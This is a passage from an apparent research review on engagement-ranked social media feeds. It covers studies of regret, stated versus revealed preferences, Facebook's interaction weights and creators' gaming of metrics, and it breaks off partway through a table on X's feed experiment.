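A deeper limitation is that an automated account has no preferences to compare with its feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the Twitter audit's data, mentions the common criticism that algorithms partly reflect what they have learned from users, so audits that ignore real users' behaviour can't show that the algorithm itself favours some kind of content. Automated accounts are better suited to testing how a feed responds to particular signals.

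In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared how TikTok responds to viewing and to explicit refusal. They trained an account to receive cooking videos, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and varied how those accounts reacted to cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not Interested". The last figure is about what a new user would see. TikTok therefore gave more weight to the refusal than to the viewing when the two conflicted.

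That is a point in TikTok's favour, but users first have to find the button, which is behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu. The effect also depended on what the account did next. In a longer experiment covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts skipped a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, they received significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often to accounts that had used the button. Someone trying to give up betting videos can therefore undo much of the effect of skipping them by briefly watching them again.

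*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations moved towards more engaging videos, sooner and more strongly in Shorts than among ordinary videos. But the recommended videos were less angry and more joyful, so ranking by engagement does not always promote anger. Anger may be common on Twitter because so much of the material there is political argument.

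### Regret

Participants in the Twitter audit judged single tweets, but people also complain about whole sessions, even ones with no bad videos. Two small studies have asked phone users what they regret.

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. An app took a screenshot every five seconds, and each evening participants reviewed the screenshots and said which sessions they regretted. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders on about 80% of a test sample. Participants regretted recommended content and comment sections most. They also regretted using the phone without a particular intention. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time, and sessions that drifted this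 way were slightly more regrettable.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, mostly students, over seven days. Regret averaged 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. It was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61) and much lower for X (2.53) and LinkedIn (1.70), though the last two contributed few sessions. Together with the Twitter audit, these ratings suggest that people can see a lot of hostility in a feed without regretting the session, and can regret time spent on pleasant videos.

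The study also tested time spent as a measure of harm. Session length had a correlation of 0.20 with regret, accounting for about 4% of the variation. The feeling of having stayed longer than intended had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, accounting for about 23%. When Ahmed and colleagues put both into one statistical model, the effect of length fell by half and the effect of overstaying hardly changed. They cite an earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use by Lukoff and colleagues, in which duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Those ratings depended instead on whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit.

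These results are evidence against using watch time as a proxy for value, and equally against assuming that more minutes mean more harm. A long session can be entertainment someone planned for the evening or an hour taken from sleep. Regret was higher at night, even after the researchers accounted for night-time sessions being longer. It also seemed higher when people had come straight from a work app, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

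The link between overstaying and regret is probably weaker than 0.48 suggests. Participants reported both in the same survey, and someone who regrets a session is more likely to remember having meant to stop sooner. The two studies together include only 38 people, who knew that researchers were studying their phone use. Neither study shows which videos caused the regret, so a service couldn't use the results to decide what to rank lower.

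### Evidence that personalisation benefits people

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from shopping. Donnelly and colleagues used a large field experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair to estimate consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. According to the summary in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026), personalised rankings produced substantial gains over showing everyone the bestsellers first, though some customers gained much more than others.

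Economists usually infer surplus from choices, so this kind of estimate takes revealed preference largely at face value. That is reasonable for furniture, because people compare several sofas, spend their own money and live with the result for years. The estimate shows that a ranking built on behaviour can help people considerably when the behaviour is deliberate, but it is weak evidence about a feed that records how long people pause while scrolling.

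Netflix is an intermediate case, since viewers choose a title from a page and then commit up to a few hours to it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modeled the choices of two million users. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between correlated at 0.86 with the results of a real experiment.

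The study also separates the effect of making a title prominent from the effect of choosing whom to show it to. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it, possibly just because the title is more prominent. This accounts for only 7% of the difference in viewing between users who receive a recommendation and average users who don't. Another 51% arises because the recipients were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% because the recommendation influences them more than it would influence other people. Netflix's system therefore finds people whom a recommendation will influence, rather than just promoting titles to everyone.

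A helpful recommender would do this, but so would one that had learned which viewers can't resist a cliffhanger. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, write that higher retention should reflect some benefit to users, but they decline to make precise claims about its value because different mechanisms would affect welfare differently.

A later experiment comes closer to measuring benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The recommender stayed unchanged for a holdout group, while other users received routine improvements to it.

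| Effect of the improvements | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes | +1.3% at each threshold |
| Positive "thumbs" ratings | +0.57% |

The fourth row covers titles that a user watched for at least 45 minutes, or in full if shorter, on the first day they played them. Aridor and colleagues call these titles "completed", although 45 minutes is less than half of most films.

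Netflix users gave more positive ratings, the closest measure here of stated preference, but these rose only about half as much as the number of titles played, and the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think the better recommender persuaded people to try extra titles they would otherwise have passed over, and that these titles were less certain to please. After allowing for this, they can't tell whether the average title suited its viewer better or worse than before.

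### How much can stated preferences prove?

All of the evidence for a gap between engagement and stated values assumes that people report their values honestly. Survey answers have no consequences for the people giving them, and people may report what sounds respectable. A participant who enjoys political insults might not admit it to a researcher. If so, the gap reflects embarrassment, and the feed is showing the person what they want.

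In the Twitter audit, participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by an average of 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1. This bias could plausibly account for the whole difference. It would do so if participants had understated their interest in one of every 15 of the algorithm's political tweets by a single step, such as answering "indifferent" when they meant "yes", and had been candid about the chronological tweets.

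Yet the same data contain a sign that people answered fairly frankly. The feed built from their answers kept attacks on their opponents and removed attacks on their own side, whereas someone trying to impress a researcher would more likely have rejected both. The larger effects, on how angry and hostile the tweets were, also don't depend on what participants said they wanted, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' text showed effects in the same direction as the participants' ratings.

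Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to sound respectable. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones. Of the 38 people who reached this stage, 34 showed a gap, which the study defined generously as engaging with low-quality news and then giving that category at most one coin.

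In interviews, 20 of these people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, so that they could express values without defending their own habits. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, their feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement ranking.

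The fictional user may explain that difference. People are often more high-minded about what others should read than about what they want to read themselves, so asking about a fictional user may have replaced one kind of socially desirable answer with another. Kim and colleagues also deliberately excluded the few people without a gap, so their results describe how people think about the gap and can't show how common it is.

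Another approach compares people's choices at different times instead of using surveys. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman studied customers of an online DVD rental service, who chose films some time before they could watch them. Customers kept films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than action films before returning them. They had chosen to order the documentaries, but on any given evening they tended to prefer something else. The difference shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which suggests that some of them learned to order what they would watch. The data can't show whether customers were better judges of what was good for them when they ordered a documentary or when they put off watching it.

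Stated preferences are therefore best treated as a second imperfect measure. They can show that engagement leaves something out, especially when people compare items without knowing how a service ranked them, but they aren't enough by themselves to establish that every disagreement is an error in the feed's ranking.

### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The gap is small for broad interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations to 698 users, found that 77% of them clicked most often on a category they had said they wanted. Their stated choices missed much of the variety in what they clicked, but this is a minor failing because people rarely list every subject that might interest them. Meta's users likewise accepted most of the interests its system had inferred for them.

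The gap between engagement and what people say they value also appears to be small, or at least not harmful, where people choose deliberately and have to spend money or an evening on the choice. For an ordinary, non-political item in a feed, engagement is probably a weak but not misleading guide to what people value. The Twitter algorithm had a slight advantage across all tweets despite failing on political ones, which implies that it did somewhat better on the rest.

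Political posts are the clearest case of engagement ranking selecting things that people want less. The measured difference in how much people want them is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and might be smaller if people answered candidly. The difference in anger is several times larger and much harder to explain away.

The gap between engagement and what people say they value is probably widest for passive viewing, though the evidence is thinner. In a feed that plays the next video automatically, time spent is a weak indicator of whether people will be glad they stayed. In the regret studies, disappointment seems to come mainly from recommended content and unplanned sessions. Such feeds also rely most on watch time and completion, because their users provide few other signals.

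## What does engagement ranking reward, and how do creators respond?

The Twitter audit compared two ways of choosing among tweets that people had already written. A ranking also influences what people write next, because they notice which of their posts reach an audience. Researchers can show that a feed favours angry posts by comparing the posts it ranks high with the ones it ranks low, but to show that it makes people write angrier posts, they need to know what those people would have written under a different ranking.

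Mark Zuckerberg described both effects in a 2018 note about "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking Facebook's rules but doesn't. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, he wrote that posts tend to attract more engagement the closer they come to the limit of what Facebook allows, even from people who later say they dislike them. Zuckerberg called this "a basic incentive problem", according to Search Engine Journal. Facebook responded by showing such posts to fewer people, so that creators would have less reason to make a post more provocative, since doing so would shrink its audience.

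### Which posts rise

Many participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had found that engaging posts tended to score badly on quality, and said that the relationship was large. It was stronger for political and health posts, and for posts that had passed through a long chain of shares. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's internal scale. Another Facebook analysis, from 2020, found that the posts with the widest reach drew more "bad for the world" ratings and fewer "good for the world" ratings from users than the average post.

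*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as "left-wing" or the name of a well-known politician, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share or retweet. On Facebook posts by liberal outlets, each such word was also associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions. Words expressing both emotion and moral judgement were associated with a much smaller increase in the odds of sharing, roughly 5% to 17% per word. That is consistent with a 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the figure at 12% on Twitter.

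The 67% probably overstates the appeal of hostility, because the researchers counted every mention of opponents, not just attacks on them. One of the most widely shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that the House had impeached President Trump, which people might have shared because it was important news. The pattern also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement with partisan accounts. Solidarity with one's own side became a significantly stronger predictor just after the attempt to assassinate Trump and after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, both in July 2024.

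Hostile language is also different from low quality. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, measured quality more directly, using expert ratings of news sites. They collected all posts with links to these sites on seven services in January 2024, more than 10 million in total, and compared posts by the same person so that the poster's popularity would not distort the result. People's links to the lowest-rated sites received about 7% more likes and shares than their own links to the highest-rated sites.

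The pattern appeared on all seven services, including Mastodon, which does not rank posts by engagement. Readers' preferences may therefore explain it, and an engagement-ranked feed would add to an existing advantage. But the 7% advantage is small, and high-quality news still received far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. On X, the only service with data on views, the relationship between quality and views was a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement.

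### Why the correlation is hard to measure

Data from inside a company can be misleading about how engagement relates to quality, because the company's feed already filters for quality. Suppose a service has 400 posts, 100 for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so the two are unrelated. The feed shows every post with high engagement or high quality, which leaves out only the 100 that are low on both. All 100 of the low-quality posts that users see are highly engaging, compared with half of the 200 high-quality posts. An analyst who looked only at what users saw would find a correlation of −0.5 between engagement and quality.

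Cunningham raises this problem about Facebook's 2019 analysis, where it is unclear whether Facebook covered all available posts or only those users saw. Mosleh and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because they collected posts whether or not a feed had promoted them.

Two experiments show that feeds ranked by both engagement predictions and quality scores can contain less untrustworthy or abusive content than chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" tweets about 8% more often than other users did. Because the ordinary feeds in both experiments used quality scores, the results don't show what engagement ranking would do without them.

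### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of creators responding to a ranking followed Facebook's overhaul of its News Feed in 2018. That January, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would do more to encourage interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

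*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports a less public motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and the company feared that users would eventually leave. Facebook measured the change's success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

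| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before these adjustments, 40 significant comments were worth more than 1,000 likes. The points, as reported, did not distinguish friendly conversations from quarrels.

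That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reason to object, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

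Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". These are unusually direct accounts of creators adapting to a ranking, but the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months following clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence. But the clashes began before the ranking changed and would have made politics angrier anyway.

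The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests mostly showed an increase in daily users. But many users the company surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had declined.

### Taking the weights away again

Facebook spent the next few years removing parts of this system. Since 2017 it had counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article, that Facebook cut the weight of all five to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would lead the system to show them more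 of it.

After the weight on "angry" went to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before. The steady activity is less surprising given that people used the reaction only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added up to only about 3% of the weight of likes. But they were much more common on misinformation and other problem posts, so the weight could still have a large effect on how those posts ranked.

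Another part of the system predicted how much commenting and sharing a post would attract as users passed it on. Facebook stopped using this prediction for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after finding in tests that this reduced the spread of false content. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other posts if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the change was judged by the same metric whose effects it was meant to correct.

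Facebook began testing less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts in August 2021 and applied the change worldwide in July 2022, according to updates to the announcement *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021). Users in the tests said in a survey that they saw less content they did not find valuable. According to an internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, the company went further than the announcement suggested and removed "all weight" on these two predictions for such posts.

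Late in 2021 the company also decided to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible. Internal research found that views of publishers the company considered high quality then fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and that complaints about misinformation rose. Most users wanted to see at least as much civic content as before. They disliked divisiveness and misinformation, but the demotion couldn't separate those from ordinary news.

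The episode also helps separate the effect of ranking from that of creators' behaviour. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 American news organisations from 2016 to February 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to their posts fell by 78%, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78%. The news organisations did not post less, so the fall in reactions reflects what Facebook showed people rather than a smaller supply of news, although post counts don't show whether outlets changed their tone.

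Talaga and colleagues found that reactions fell most for low-quality outlets, whereas Facebook's internal research had found that views fell more for high-quality ones. Both findings may be right, since they use different measures. Meta changed course again in January 2025, and its *Our Approach to Political Content* now says that the company will treat political posts more like other content. Reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets, though the data cover only the first few weeks.

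### Tactics follow the metric

Creators on Facebook have repeatedly exploited whichever action earned the most points. Until 2020, a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop was worth 15 likes, and people often used such comments to push posts up the feed. Others asked their followers to like, comment or share. Meta's *New Signals to Show You More Authentic and Timely Stories* (2017) describes how Facebook collected posts from Pages that did this and trained a model to recognise similar posts elsewhere. The company also gave live video up to 600 times the normal weight to encourage people to use it. According to one internal document, this caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos.

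A metric based on clicks rewards misleading thumbnails and titles that leave out the fact a reader wants. Watch time rewards padding, at least until viewers get bored and leave. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time had also rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

Completion rate makes the first and last few seconds of a video especially valuable. In the earlier example of a 60-second video, five of ten viewers finished and the average share watched was 55%. If a more startling opening had kept two of the others watching to the end, the average would have risen to 73%, even though the rest of the video was the same. Withholding the result of a recipe or a prank until the last second can also raise the average. A clip that loops without an obvious join can score even higher. If half the viewers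 of a ten-second clip watch it twice and the rest watch it once, the average share watched is 150%.

These calculations show which tactics completion rate rewards, but not how often creators use them or whether viewers mind. The two viewers may benefit from some of their extra watch time, since a strong opening also helps people find a video they will enjoy. A strong opening becomes a problem when it leads viewers to expect something that the rest of the video doesn't deliver.

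### When readers can't see the trick

Whether such tactics drive out good work depends partly on whether people can detect them in time. Cunningham gives a simple model in which they can't. Honest publishers pick their most appealing headlines from those that are true, while dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines. A headline with appeal *s* is worth *s* to a reader if it comes from an honest publisher and nothing if it comes from a dishonest one.

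Readers know that some headlines are false but can't tell which, so they discount the ones that seem too good. Dishonest publishers choose whichever headlines attract the most clicks, and as they crowd into these, readers trust them less. This continues until every headline above some level of appeal κ attracts clicks at the same rate. If both types of publisher produce equally many headlines, the model implies that

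P(true) = κ / *s* for headlines with appeal above κ.

Suppose κ is 2. A headline with appeal 4 is then true half the time, and one with appeal 10 a fifth of the time. Both are worth 2 to readers on average, so both get the same number of clicks. Headlines with appeal below 2 are all true but get fewer clicks. Engagement and truth are therefore negatively related, even though readers are sceptical and reason correctly.

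### When gaming and quality rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, assume instead that users can see what they are getting and will refuse anything that isn't worth their time. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality (*Q*) and how much gaming (*G*) to put into it. Gaming means anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for users, such as clickbait, offensiveness or moreishness. In a simple version of the model,

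engagement = *Q* + *G*,

creator's cost = *Q* + γ*G*,

user's benefit = *Q* − *G*/*t* + α.

Here γ, the cost of gaming relative to quality, is less than 1, so gaming raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. A user's tolerance for gaming is *t*, and α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, compared with the user's best alternative. The service shows each user the most engaging item whose benefit to that user is not negative, and its creator earns 1.

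A creator who wants to be more engaging will add gaming first, until the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, more gaming would drive the user away unless the creator also adds quality to make up for it. The least quality that will do is

*Q* = *G*/*t* − α, or zero if this is negative.

If *t* and α are both 1, an item with one unit of gaming needs no quality, one with two units needs one unit of quality, and one with three needs two. The items with the most gaming therefore have the highest quality. The paper proves that quality never falls as gaming rises, provided that gaming costs something and all users are equally tolerant. If tolerance varies, the relationship holds among items aimed at the same type of user but not necessarily across all items.

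The table applies the paper's formulas to two competing creators, with *t* and α again equal to 1.

| What the service ranks by | Relative cost of gaming (γ) | Average quality of items consumed | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Any | 0 | 1 |

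When gaming takes more effort, average quality falls, because creators still have to game the ranking to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that services might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, since creators would no longer have to spend effort learning how to game them. However, the last column shows that users in this example benefit slightly more when gaming takes more effort, because the extra quality that comes with easier gaming only makes up for the extra gaming.

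In this example, users do better with random choice than with engagement ranking because random choice gives creators no reason to game the metric, and an item made without effort is still worth 1. The paper proves that this holds whenever users are equally tolerant and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either method. In a variant with two types of user, engagement ranking can be better than random choice.

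Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. When users differ widely in their tolerance, each creator aims at a small group and so invests little. A company that cared only about engagement might then prefer to rank by quality, if it could measure quality.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the predicted link between gaming and quality on the tweets from the Twitter audit, using the author's anger as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both correlations are small, and because likes are an engagement metric, the result may show only that angry tweets get more likes, which could happen even if they were worse.

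The two models disagree about quality mainly because they assume different things about what people can see. Immorlica and colleagues' assumption suits comedy videos, while Cunningham's suits claims about vaccines or elections. This fits the experience of the workshop participants, who found that engagement and quality conflicted most in political and health posts.

### Copies and mass production

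Both models leave out the option of reusing other people's work. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement, so they didn't need to make good content or have much skill at gaming the ranking. The problem persisted in 2021 and 2022, when between 60% and 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook listed each quarter failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was unoriginal.

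Copying can also reduce the supply of good work. Cunningham points out that most people who post on social media do it for enjoyment, with little prospect of payment, and thinks Facebook alienated many of them by letting copies spread. High-quality creators took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok.

Generative AI could make this strategy cheaper, because an account can produce new variations on a successful video instead of reposting it, which would also make the copying harder to detect. Immorlica and colleagues' model fixes the number of creators and allows each of them only one item, so although it may seem to suggest that lower production costs will raise quality, that result may not apply here. An account that can make a thousand videos can upload them all and see which ones hold people's attention, instead of having to judge in advance.

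## Do feeds built on engagement change their users' habits and opinions?

Creators change their work to suit a ranking. Users may also change, often without meaning to, by opening an app more often or adopting different opinions. Either change would make engagement a worse guide to what people want. If using a feed has gotten someone into the habit of checking it every hour, those visits reflect the feed's influence as well as the person's tastes.

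### How much use comes from habit and weak self-control

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something now makes a person use it more later, and a self-control problem, in which a person uses something more than they planned to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure each of these.

In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, their use was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, about a fifth of the original reduction.

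To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the following day. People who always follow their plans have no reason to restrict themselves, but 89% of those offered limits used them without being paid to. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

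Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, contrary to an assumption of the two-selves model.

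The 31% applies to people who volunteered for a study of phone use, and it rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population. But the researchers also used surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-video feeds.

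People can overuse social media and still be better off than they would be without it. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from weak self-control at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and they cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Habit formation isn't harmful in itself either, since someone may use a service more because they have learned to get more out of it.

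### What happens when people leave

Researchers can also study what a service does to its users by paying some of them to stop using it. The largest such trial, described in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), took place before the 2020 American election. It was a partnership between academics and Meta in which the academics had the final say over the analysis. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks off the service.

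Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported the results for mood in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They combined answers about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious into an index. Leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD, though the Instagram result missed the preregistered significance threshold after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much as psychological interventions, for which they cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trial before the 2022 French presidential election. It pools its result with those of earlier trials and also finds a small gain, of 0.05 SD.

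Small average effects are hard to interpret because people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. Both groups spent about eight minutes a day of that time on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. The trial therefore compared Facebook or Instagram with a mix of activities that included other feeds ranked by engagement. The results could mean that such feeds do little harm, or that people replaced one feed with a similar one.

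The participants were also unusual. Of the 673,388 people who clicked on the invitation on Facebook, only 52,821 consented and were willing to leave for the payment offered. People who valued the service highly would have been more likely to refuse.

The trial did support the finding on habits. Between the end of the payments and late December, people who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than their control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less time on it than theirs. Opinions changed much less, and leaving either service had no significant effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook made people worse at recognising recent news events, and leaving either service reduced their political activity, mostly online.

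### Staying because others stay

All of these participants left while their friends stayed. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a monetary value on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, alone or together. Some of the offers were real, so participants had a financial reason to answer honestly. The table shows average answers from current users.

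| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Wants to be paid $55 | Wants to be paid $47 |
| The user, while other participants on campus are also asked to leave | Wants to be paid $39 | Wants to be paid $37 |
| The user and all other participants on campus | Would **pay $24** | Would **pay $6** |

The first and last rows are consistent because they involve different comparisons. If a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, the last row implies that a month in which everyone uses it, including this person, is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse than that, or −$79. The average user is therefore better off staying when everyone else stays, but would prefer that everyone left.

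Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product that gives them a bad experience. Another answer is that if a popular service makes life worse for people who aren't on it, users may keep coming back even though they would be better off if it didn't exist. Among users who wished they could switch the service off for everyone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out this effect because it treats users' alternatives as fixed.

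Users disagreed more than the averages suggest, and the two ways of asking rank the apps in opposite order. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the service on campus. But when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. A month without an app on one campus is also different from a world without it, and college students may depend more than other people on what their peers are doing.

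None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. Each compares using a service with using it less or not at all, but a service also includes messages from friends, notifications, autoplay and the videos themselves. The phone study also counted time in web browsers, which people can spend on sites with no feed. Students would also fear missing out if everyone on their campus used a chronological feed. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the same service and change only what the feed shows them.

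### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In another part of the 2020 partnership with Meta, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds during the election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and, as mentioned earlier, more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

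The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) changed one feature of the feed instead of replacing the whole ranking. It cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from sources on the other political side and less incivility. None of eight preregistered measures of attitudes, including feelings about the other party and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

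These results are strong evidence that changing a feed's ranking for a few months during a presidential campaign does little to the opinions of long-time users. They are weaker evidence that the ranking never affected those opinions, because changing it might not reverse an effect it had already had.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on for people who had been without it and off for people who had been using it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 American users completed the study.

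The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Kremlin one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 (not significant) |
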